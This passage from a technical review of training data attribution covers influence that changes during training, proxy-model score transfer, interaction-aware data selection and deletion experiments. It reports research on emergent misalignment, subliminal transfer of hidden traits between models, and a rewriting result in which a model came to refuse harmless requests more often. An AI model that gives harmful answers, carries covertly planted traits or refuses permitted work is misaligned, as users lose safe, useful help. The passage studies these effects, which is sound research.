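Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (1 − q)C₁ + qC₂ + q(1 − q)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

The first two terms add up to the average covariance within the phases. The last term is the covariance between phases, which arises because the losses differ between the phases. It is zero when all the probability is in one phase and largest when the probability is split evenly.

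In the table, the covariance is −0.05 within each phase, and both losses are lower by 1 in the second phase.

| Probability in the second phase | Within phases | Between phases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| 90% | −0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| 99% | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Before the transition, extra weight on i slightly harms j. During the transition it helps j, because it makes the second phase more likely and j's loss is lower there. Afterwards it slightly harms j again. The effect changes sign when about 5% of the probability is in the second phase, and again at about 95%.

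The between-phase term is largest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases, so a peak in influence can show which examples a transition affects most. If the new phase lowered the loss on i but raised it on j, the term would be negative and the harm would increase instead. Influence can also change sign permanently, if C₁ and C₂ have opposite signs.

If a local sampler's chains start in one phase and the penalty keeps them there, they never record the losses in the other phase, so the estimate omits the between-phase term.

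### A network that learns about animals and plants

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a task that Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli had used in 2019. A small network learns which of 15 features belong to each of eight living things. Four are plants and four are animals, and the animals are divided into mammals (including dog and cat) and birds (including sparrow). The network has two layers and no nonlinear parts, so researchers can work out its training mathematically.

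It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. If a distinction has strength s in the data, the network's version of it grows as

g(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where g₀ is its small starting value and τ sets the time scale. The curve stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · log(s/g₀ − 1)

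so a distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. The broadest distinctions are the strongest.

Extra weight on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" while it is learning to separate animals from plants, but harms "sparrow" once the network starts separating mammals from birds. In an idealised case, the network still gives all four animals the same prediction at the start of this later stage. Two of the four have wings, so the best shared prediction for wings is 0.5, and the squared error for sparrow is 0.25. Doubling the weight on dog lowers the shared prediction to 0.4 and raises sparrow's error to 0.36. This conflict doesn't arise for features that all animals share, so at the earlier stage dog and sparrow change the network's predictions in the same direction.

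Lee and colleagues checked the sampled curves against other methods. They derived the influence mathematically from the growth formula, using a 10% cut in an example's weight. They also retrained the network without each example in turn and compared the losses on the others throughout training. Both methods gave curves similar in shape to the sampled ones, including the changes of sign.

For the third check, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. Each figure is the difference in loss summed over the 100 epochs of removal, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted to the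 end of training.

The retraining results are strong evidence against state independence because they don't rely on the sampler. The close match with the sampled curves is weaker evidence, since Lee and colleagues displayed the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. The results also don't show that a mixture of two phases causes the change of sign. The mathematical curve comes from the path of gradient descent, and damped influence functions computed at successive checkpoints show a similar pattern. The ordinary formula can therefore reveal changing influence too, if the user applies it to earlier checkpoints as well as the final model.

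### Repeated text and brackets in Pythia

Lee and colleagues then measured influence between individual tokens in Pythia-14M, using 600 short sequences from the Pile. They sorted the tokens by their role in the text, such as word endings, opening delimiters, closing delimiters and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it follows the same token that it followed earlier, as "Potter" does when "Harry Potter" appears a second time. Language models learn to predict such tokens with induction heads, components that find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

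For each pair of classes, they averaged the correlations between token losses, leaving out pairs of identical tokens. The positive influence of induction tokens on one another began to increase at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000, and then declined. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues had found that the model's machinery for induction started to develop and peaked at about the same times.

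The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on strings made of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and no two strings shared any tokens. Influence between the repeated halves of different strings jumped just after the induction heads began to form. Influence between the first halves, which contain nothing to copy, stayed low. Because the strings had only their structure in common, this is good evidence that the score reflected a skill rather than shared vocabulary.

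On average, opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but they soon began to harm each other, and did so increasingly as the model learned to tell them apart. This average combines different kinds of delimiter. When Lee and colleagues separated them, curly, square and angle brackets came to help the matching bracket of the same type, while parentheses did not. A class average can therefore show harm even when some pairs in the class help each other, and a switch from help to harm in the average need not occur in any particular pair.

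The correlations also leave out how much each loss varies, so they can't show how much extra training on one token would change the loss on another. Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings whose scores best identified a token's class, but the other settings they tried gave similar curves. They did not retrain a model to check the delimiter result.

### Giving the same data extra weight at different times

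They tested the timing of induction data directly. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during a 500-step window. The runs differed only in whether that window started at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming. In the window starting at step 2,000, it made little difference to the timing. In later windows, it made the heads form earlier, in some cases at about step 5,000. In the unmodified run, the influence of induction tokens on one another rose slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster afterwards, so the influence score was a fair guide to when extra weight would help.

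All the runs shared the same initial values and data order. This makes the comparison clean, but another seed might have a different critical window, or none. The comparison run gave no tokens extra weight, so multiplying the loss on some other class of tokens by 4 early in training might have been just as disruptive.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, call the earlier work "primarily observational", which overlooks this experiment, and report more extensive interventions. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they used influence functions to find the training sequences that most strengthened particular induction heads. Many of these sequences were full of repetitive code or markup. When they removed up to 10% of the data, chosen by influence score, while the heads were forming, the heads formed later. Repeating high-scoring sequences made them form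 earlier, and removing or repeating random sequences had little effect. The modified and unmodified models ended with similar induction scores, so the interventions changed when the heads formed more than how strong they became.

High-scoring sequences were spread evenly through the training data. When Chen, Luo and Pan took some from earlier or later in the run and inserted them at steps 1,400 to 1,500, they worked about as well as sequences from nearby steps. They conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, and that useful sequences make them form sooner. The result is also compatible with a critical window, because they changed where the sequences came from but always showed them to the model at the same stage. Suitable text may be available throughout training while the model's state determines how much effect it has.

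The results in *Patterning* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the experiment on timing. A small language model formed induction heads earlier and more strongly when the researchers amplified induction patterns from the start of training, and suppressing those patterns prevented the heads from forming. Lee and colleagues found that an early boost did harm, but their boost lasted only 500 steps. A boost that continues while the heads form could make up for a poor start. The two studies also selected their induction data differently. Comparing a short early boost with a continuous one in the same model, over several seeds, would show whether duration explains the disagreement.

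### Subjects that matter early or late

Whole subjects can also gain or lose influence during training. Nishida and colleagues scored examples by how far each one moved a model towards its final parameters, using 18 versions of Pythia with 154 checkpoints each. Literature was relatively prominent among the high-scoring examples early in training, and science and technology became more prominent later. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and seeds, except in one run that trained badly.

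The pattern did not appear consistently when TracIn-style scores used the loss on a particular subject as the target. With that target, examples from the same subject as the test text tended to score highest early in training. The stage at which an example has the most influence therefore depends on the target, so a finding about progress towards the final parameters doesn't show when to train on science to improve a model's performance on science.

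### Totals that cancel

TracIn and SOURCE add up contributions from different stages of training. Lee and colleagues warn that the sum can hide opposite effects. If an example lowers a test loss by 3 early in training and raises it by 3 later, its total is 0, the same as that of an example that had no effect at any stage.

The total is a valid answer to how much the example changed the loss over the whole run, and Lee and colleagues accept that a cumulative score may measure this accurately. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model learned a skill, or whether to stop training on the example halfway through. The separate effects suggest that stopping might help, but only retraining can confirm it.

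Adding up Bayesian scores from successive checkpoints would not give a training example's effect on the final model. Each score describes a change near its own checkpoint, and later training can erase much of that change, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* found for data from the long middle stretch of a run. TracIn already computes a separate term for each checkpoint, so users can keep the terms as well as their sum and check whether the terms change sign during training.

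## Using scores from one model on another

Scoring training data for a large model can take far more computation than training it. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) consider a language model with 760 million parameters and a pool of 80 million text passages. They estimate that scoring every passage with TRAK, a method related to influence functions, takes nearly 40 times as much computation as training the model, partly because the model trains on less than a tenth of the pool. With a model of 125 million parameters, the whole job takes about a sixth of the computation.

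Developers often score data on a small proxy model and use the results to choose data for a large one. For this to work, it is not enough that the scores stay stable when the random seed changes, because the two models have different parameters and may have learned different things.

### Whole datasets affect small and large models alike

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether changing the training data has similar effects on models of different sizes. They used ten training sets, six from sources such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown code, and four selected by algorithms, one of which looked for the most harmful text. On each set they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and smaller models, some with as few as 40 million, on less text. For each of six test sets, they then correlated the small and large models' losses across the ten training sets.

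The losses were highly correlated for a proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the reference model. (The paper's appendix instead lists 80 million parameters and a factor of 85.) For the smallest proxy, trained with 370 times less computation, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. On two other tests, proxies that answered no better than chance still had losses that followed the large model's. A model's loss can improve by an amount too small to change any of its answers.

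Training sets as different as books and code should produce large differences in loss, which makes agreement between the proxy and the large model easier to find. Agreement was less consistent for individual test examples. The proxy's losses followed the large model's on most examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, but on fewer from SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on image networks of different widths and measured how well the scores predicted the widest network's outputs. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the LDS was 0.21 with the widest network's own scores and at least 0.19 with scores from smaller proxy networks, including one 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

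These figures show that the proxies' scores were almost as useful as the large network's own, but the two sets of scores may still have disagreed. If two sets of predictions each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.92 to 1.

### Choosing data for another model

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, had already used one language model to choose fine-tuning data for another. Their pool held about 270,000 instructions with answers, and they wanted to improve a particular skill, given a few examples of it. The method has four steps:

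1. Train the selection model briefly on a random 5% of the pool.
2. For each candidate, compute the direction in which the Adam optimiser would move the parameters, and compress it.
3. Compare that direction with the average gradient on the examples of the skill, and keep the 5% of candidates that match best.
4. Train the target model on those candidates.

LESS improved on random selection by 2 to 5 percentage points and lost little of that gain when a different model selected the data. The selections transferred to larger models and to models from other families. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters could select useful data for larger Pythia models.

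Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used proxies to choose pretraining data for their 760-million-parameter model. Selecting data with any of the proxies worked better than selecting it at random, and the advantage began to shrink only when training the proxy took about a quarter of the computation used to train the large model.

A selection can work well even if the two models rank individual examples differently. When a pool contains many examples that teach the same skill, the two models' scores can lead to different selections that both work. Better test results therefore show that the selected set is useful, but not that each example's score is correct.

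Differences in architecture seem to matter more than differences in size. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), proxies with an architecture similar to the target's remained effective when their size differed, while those with another architecture could do substantially worse. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports mixed results even for a single proxy. Its experiments used rankings from the one-billion-parameter language model OLMo2-1B to choose which examples to rewrite for three other models. The rewriting had a weaker or stronger effect than with the target model's own ranking, depending on the model, the training stage and whether the examples came from the top or bottom of the ranking.

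### When rankings disagree

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rankings from different models. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers took three sets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, and scored the same 5,900 examples from each set on models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families.

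For the advice about cars, most rank correlations between models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If models differed only by noise between runs, their scores should also correlate at about 0.8, so that noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

Paulo and colleagues then removed parts of the data and retrained, with 12 combinations of initial values and data order for each experiment. OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers 45% of the time after training on all the career advice. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

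Scores from other models usually produced a smaller gap than a model's own scores. This was also true when Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were retrained, although the other models' scores still had some predictive value. Neither a shared family nor a similar size reliably predicted good transfer. Scores could also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other.

Scores can fail even when the architecture stays the same. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used influence functions to estimate how each pair affected the loss on MNLI, a similar dataset, then retrained the model on only the best-ranked or only the worst-ranked pairs, keeping between 25% and 75% of the data.

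Both kinds of subset did much worse on MNLI than random subsets of the same size. Pairs from the middle of the ranking did as well as random ones or slightly better, and no subset beat the full dataset. Searching for better training settings barely helped.

If the scores were only noise, the ranked subsets would have performed like random ones, so the scores contained some information, though not about which pairs to keep. Kocijan and Bowman looked through the data and found no obvious pattern. Extreme scores of either sign may have picked out unusual pairs, leaving too few ordinary ones to learn from. Removing most of the data is also a much larger change than an influence function describes. The experiment is therefore evidence against carrying scores over to a very different training set, but it doesn't test transfer between architectures.

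### Data that affect only some models

The influence of the same data can also depend on a model's starting point. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model called the teacher is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard answers containing anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without the instruction, then ask it to name its favourite animal. The student may now choose cats more often.

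According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different initial values. They also gave a theoretical reason why a shared start should help, which a simple case illustrates. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one training step on the trait moves the teacher by

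δ = −α · ∇L

where L is the loss on the trait and α is the learning rate. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student by η · JᵀJδ, where η is its learning rate. To first order, this changes its loss on the trait by

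∇L · (η · JᵀJδ) = −(η/α) · ‖Jδ‖²

The change in the student's loss on the trait can't be positive, so copying the teacher on any input either strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J and a different ∇L, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so copying the teacher can raise or lower its loss on the trait.

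Control experiments help to locate the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within the answers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. After training on OLMo's numbers, for example, Qwen chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the base model. But four of the six rates fell below the base model's, by as much as 5.8 points. Training on numbers may itself lower these rates, which could hide a small transfer.

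Tang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each student with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They counted a run as a clear success if the student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, except where noted.

| What teacher and student share | Clear successes | Median rise among successes (percentage points) |
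|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial values but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not initial values | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither initial values nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. But the same data had a much larger effect on the teacher's own base model. In OLMo, clear successes were more common when the models shared a training corpus but had different initial values (48%) than when they shared initial values but had different corpora (37%), so what two models have learned can matter as much as their initial values.

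The effect also depends on how the researchers train and question the student. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called it ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. They also found that the effect disappeared unless they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia by training all the parameters. A failure to transfer in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the data can't affect that model.

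Sharing a starting point with the teacher mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of from numbers. Those probabilities include the ones for animal words, which mean much the same to every model. Similarly, a passage that plainly teaches a fact is more likely to affect two models in the same way than a pattern that only one of them associates with a trait.

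### Why sources can agree when examples do not

Averages over large data sources can agree across models even when scores for individual examples hardly do. Suppose a score is the sum of three independent parts: an effect of the source that both models share, with variance G, an effect of the source that is specific to one model, with variance W, and an effect of the individual example that is also specific to one model, with variance V. The correlation between the two models' average scores for m examples per source is then

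G / (G + W + V/m)

If G is 5, W is 0 and V is 95, the correlation is 0.05 for single examples but 0.98 for averages over 1,000 examples. If W is 5 instead, the correlation for averages is only 0.50, and averaging over more examples can't raise it above that.

This fits the difference between the two kinds of experiment. The ten training sets used by Khaddaj and colleagues differed widely, so the effect shared by examples from the same source could be large. Each set of wrong advice came from one narrow source, so only the differences between individual examples remained.

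W can be large when one model already knows what a source teaches. Arithmetic exercises may help a small model that can't yet add but have little effect on a large one that can. The same text can also have effects of opposite sign on two models at different stages of learning. Sindlinger and colleagues compared GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For some grammatical and factual targets, the kind of example with the highest scores changed with the scale of the model, while for others it was steadier.

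### Testing a transfer

Before using a small model's scores to choose data for a large one, a developer can check them on a sample:

1. **Decide what the scores are for.** Choosing between Wikipedia and books requires agreement on source averages. Keeping the best 5% of examples requires agreement at the top of the ranking, and explaining one answer requires agreement on individual pairs of training and test examples.
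2. **Score the same random sample on both models.** Use the same method and targets, and at least two seeds per model. By the cost estimates of Khaddaj and colleagues, scoring a random 1% of their pool on the 760-million-parameter model would take about 40% as much computation as training it.
3. **Compare the scores at the level the decision needs.** The agreement between seeds of the same model shows how much to expect. A sample of 1,000 has only 50 examples in its top 5%, and two unrelated rankings would share two or three of them, so a decision about the top of the ranking needs a larger sample.
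4. **Retrain the large model.** Compare data chosen by the small model's scores, data chosen by the large model's own scores, and random data of the same amount, with several seeds for each. If the whole pool is too expensive to score on the large model, make all three selections from the sample.

The result can be expressed as the share of the benefit that remains after the transfer. If the large model's own scores improve accuracy by 4 points over random selection and the small model's scores improve it by 3, three quarters of the benefit remains. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff when scoring on the small model takes one sixth of the compute.

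If the large model doesn't exist yet, the developer can run the same test on models of two or three intermediate sizes. If agreement falls as the gap in size grows, that is a reason to score on a larger proxy. Steady agreement is encouraging, but the large model may still learn something that none of the smaller ones did, so the comparison is worth repeating on an early checkpoint of the large model.

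## Selecting, removing and paying for data when examples interact

Even accurate scores from the right model can lead to a poor choice of data. Similar training examples have similar scores, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring examples tends to collect near-copies that add little to one another.

### How much two examples overlap

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, by Heo, Yun and colleagues, corrects for this overlap with a term for every pair of examples. Let

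uᵢ = (1/n) · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

be the influence function's estimate of how the parameters shift when training leaves out example i, and let u_S be the sum of these shifts over a group S. The usual score treats the test loss L as a straight line, which gives ∇L · u_S for the group. Heo and colleagues keep the next term of the expansion as well. With H_L for the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss,

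rise in loss after removing S ≈ ∇L · u_S + ½ · u_Sᵀ H_L u_S

Adding S to data that lack it shifts the parameters by −u_S instead. This flips the sign of the first term but not of the second, where the shift appears twice:

fall in loss after adding S ≈ ∇L · u_S − ½ · u_Sᵀ H_L u_S

Multiplying out the last term gives ½κᵢᵢ for each example and κᵢⱼ for each pair, where κᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ H_L uⱼ. If the test loss curves upwards, κᵢⱼ is positive for examples that move the model in similar directions. The sum of their scores then overstates the gain from adding them and understates the harm from removing them.

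Suppose a model has one parameter, w = 6, and the test loss is (w − 10)², which is 16. Two near-copies each move w by 1. Adding both takes w to 8 and the loss to 4, a fall of 12. If the training data already contain both, removing them takes w to 4 and the loss to 36, a rise of 20. Each copy has a score of 8, so the scores sum to 16 in both cases. The loss has curvature 2, so the correction for moving w by 2 is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Subtracting this from 16 gives the exact fall, and adding it gives the exact rise.

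Labels determine which similar examples overlap. In a logistic regression with two classes, the gradient of the loss on example i is (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is the label, 0 or 1. Substituting this into κᵢⱼ gives

κᵢⱼ = (1/n²) · (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)(ŷⱼ − yⱼ) · xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ H_L H⁻¹ xⱼ

The last factor measures how similar the two sets of features are. Take two similar photographs, each with a predicted probability of 0.7 of showing a dog. If both are labelled "dog", the product of the two errors is (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09, and the pair is redundant because both examples push the boundary between the classes the same way, so the second adds less than the first. If one is labelled "cat", the product is (−0.3) × 0.7 = −0.21, and the pair is complementary because the examples push the boundary from opposite sides, which helps to fix its position.

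Heo and colleagues extend the formula to deep classifiers by replacing the features with the derivatives of the network's output. In three image classifiers, pairs from the same class had the highest average κ, and pairs from different classes that looked alike had the lowest.

They also tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, removing groups of 100 or 400 similar examples and retraining. Its ranking of the groups' effects matched the measured ranking better than the plain sum's did in all six, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher. The second-order term of Basu and colleagues, which tracks how the parameters respond to a removal, gave unstable results. Adding that term to the new estimate made little difference or made the estimate worse.

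The interaction term omits something that Basu and colleagues include. If the target is linear in the parameters, like the predicted height of the 10 kg chair, H_L is zero and so is the term, so it can't correct any of the errors in the chair example.

### Choosing examples one at a time

To select data, Heo and colleagues build the set step by step. The predicted gain from adding example i to a selection S is

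score of i − u_Sᵀ H_L uᵢ − ½κᵢᵢ

The middle term is the overlap with what the selection already contains. The procedure is:

1. For every candidate, compute the score, the shift uᵢ and the product H_L uᵢ.
2. Select the candidate with the largest predicted gain.
3. Add its H_L uᵢ to a running total.
4. Use the total to update the gain of every remaining candidate, then return to step 2 until the selection is full.

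With w at 6, the first near-copy has a gain of 7, and once it is selected, the second has a gain of 5. If a third candidate affects a different parameter and has a gain of 6, the procedure selects it before the second copy, for a total gain of 13. A fixed ranking by separate gains would select both copies, for a total of 12.

The largest test used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and the same pool of about 270,000 instructions as LESS. Each method selected 13,534 examples (5% of the pool) for each of seven tasks, and Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each selection with five random seeds. The additive method used the same pipeline without the interaction term. Two other methods, RDS+ and NV-Embed, picked the candidates whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) were closest to those of the task. The table shows test scores on four of the tasks, the average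 over all seven, and the hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | ECQA | SQuAD | Average of seven | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 69.85 | 75.76 | 63.00 | – |
| Additive scores | 19.35 | 20.63 | 69.52 | 76.92 | 57.31 | 31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 71.19 | 76.73 | 61.17 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 70.88 | 57.60 | 61.09 | 23 |
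| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 71.75 | 76.52 | 61.82 | 109 |
| With interaction term | 52.69 | 30.94 | 71.17 | 79.87 | 66.85 | 31 |

Adding the interaction term changed the selection from worse than random to the best on average, and took almost no extra time. Once the gradients were ready, choosing the examples took 0.07 hours per task. About half of the improvement over additive scores came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the additive selection did very badly. The advantage over random selection was spread more evenly across the tasks.

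The two embedding methods gave the best results on GSM8K, and NV-Embed also came first on ECQA, a test of common sense. Heo and colleagues suggest that embedding similarity works well on GSM8K because the problems are short and much alike, so the most similar texts in the pool are also the most useful. On average, though, both embedding methods did worse than random selection.

In a smaller experiment, Heo and colleagues chose handwritten digits from a pool of 5,000. At small budgets, additive selection, which takes the highest-scoring digits, drew from only a few of the ten classes, and a network trained on those digits did worse than one trained on digits chosen at random. Selections made with the interaction term were as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss.

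### Removing, refitting and rescoring

The corresponding method for removal refits the model after every deletion. Kuschnig and colleagues proposed it for linear regression in 2021, and Hu and colleagues call it the adaptive greedy algorithm:

1. Fit the model to the current data and score every example.
2. Remove the example whose removal changes the target most in the direction of interest.
3. Refit, rescore and remove again, until the group is large enough or no removal helps.

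Suppose someone wants to lower the predicted height of the 10 kg chair by removing two of the four chairs. Only the 9.5 kg chair lowers the prediction when removed alone, so a fixed ranking gives no reason to choose any particular second chair. Once it is gone, removing the 9 kg chair lowers the prediction further, so the adaptive algorithm removes that chair next. Removing both lowers the prediction by 3.4 cm, the largest drop possible from removing any two chairs.

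With exact scores, this works for two examples because the joint effect of removing a pair is the effect of removing the first plus the effect of removing the second once the first is gone. Choosing the largest second effect therefore gives the best pair that includes the first choice. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best group of at most two in a setting where cancellation makes a fixed ranking fail, provided that the most influential example belongs to that group. If it does not, the algorithm's first choice is wrong and later steps can't correct it.

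Clusters of copies can cause this error. If the two sets of five duplicates whose ranking reversed earlier have no cross-leverage, the algorithm starts with the second set, where a single removal has more effect. Each removal makes the next one in that set more effective and leaves the scores in the first set unchanged. Because the algorithm compares only single removals, its first five delete the whole second set, although deleting the first set would have had a larger effect.

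Hu and colleagues found that adaptive removal had a larger average effect than removal by a fixed ranking at every group size they tried, in a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Adaptive removal takes much more computation for networks. They averaged over five models to reduce noise, so removing 50 examples one at a time would take 250 training runs, and they used approximations in the experiments to reduce the computation.

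Refitting takes much less computation in ordinary statistics, where Huang and colleagues ask whether dropping less than 1% of a dataset would reverse a conclusion. One of their datasets records the activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse brain cells. Removing 172 cells changes the slope relating the two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. Summed influence estimates and summed exact effects both missed this, even when up to 656 cells could be removed, but the adaptive method found the 172. One gene had a value of zero in 99.5% of the cells, so the slope depended on the few cells with nonzero values.

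The same thing happened with 340 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Three houses with pools were enough to reverse the relationship between pool area and price, and only the adaptive methods and some optimisation methods that need a lot of computation found them. In a sample of sparrow measurements, by contrast, a single bird reversed the result, and summed scores found it easily.

On a dataset with 75,000 rows and 50 features, adaptive removal with exact effects took 76 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.03 seconds for summed influence estimates. Huang and colleagues recommend the adaptive method where time allows, along with plots of the data, because points with extreme leverage are often easy to see. They know of artificial datasets on which the adaptive method fails, so finding no decisive group does not prove that none exists. If a method does find a group, refitting once without it shows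 whether the group is decisive.

### When deleting or reweighting changes little

For some behaviours of language models, deleting even a large share of the training examples has hardly any effect. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned the OLMo 3 7B model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with influence functions, with classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, and with another language model that read each text. Removing the top 10% or 25% rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing random examples did, and the main exception was refusing harmful requests.

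Redundancy can explain this result. If thousands of examples can each bring out a behaviour, enough remain after a 25% deletion, however good the ranking. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, all the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned most of them in earlier training and that almost any chat-style fine-tuning brings them out. Anyone planning a deletion can run the same check by training on data with no apparent connection to the behaviour. If the behaviour still appears, removing the top-ranked examples is unlikely to eliminate it.

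Deletion works better when the cause is narrow. As a control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the data by each method:

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
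| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions barely beat random removal, even though they found more of the bad advice than the method based on changes in the model's internal activity. Which examples remain can therefore matter as much as how many remain. *Concept Influence* (2026) also filtered narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, to make a model less or more harmful. Scores based on a concept inside the model worked best. Removing examples with influence functions raised accuracy by only 1.5% in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025).

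*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, separates the choice of examples from the change made to them. The researchers wanted to change how often a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. From 64,000 fine-tuning examples, they picked the 1,600 with the highest influence scores, the 1,600 with the lowest, or 1,600 at random. They then deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers but not their questions, and retrained with the same data order each time.

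Deleting or doubling the examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was not reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Changing the weight or number of examples did not produce a consistent pattern either. Redundancy may again be responsible, since 62,400 other examples remained. Another possible reason is that the influence function describes small changes around a trained model, whereas Luo and colleagues retrained from the base model.

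Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined after Luo and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with statements that the question could not be answered.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scorers rewritten | Lowest scorers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
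| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples had the largest effect in three of the four models. Many of these examples confidently answered vague or unanswerable questions, so there was more to change. Rewriting the answers to encourage a reply had the opposite effect, and both effects generally grew with the number of examples.

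The scores helped find questions where a new answer would make a difference, but they did not reliably predict the effect of the original answers. The success of rewriting does not show that they can, because a rewritten answer has a different gradient from the original.

The rewriting also made the models decline more questions that they could have answered. In a version of the experiment about harmful requests, rewriting the highest-scoring examples in OLMo2-7B's data raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88. But its score on XSTest, which checks that a model does not refuse harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

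### Dividing credit among 100 copies

Redundancy causes a different problem when money depends on the scores. Consider a model with one parameter, w, which is also its prediction. Training minimises the sum of (w − 10)² over all copies of one example, plus a small penalty of 0.01w². With c copies, the prediction is

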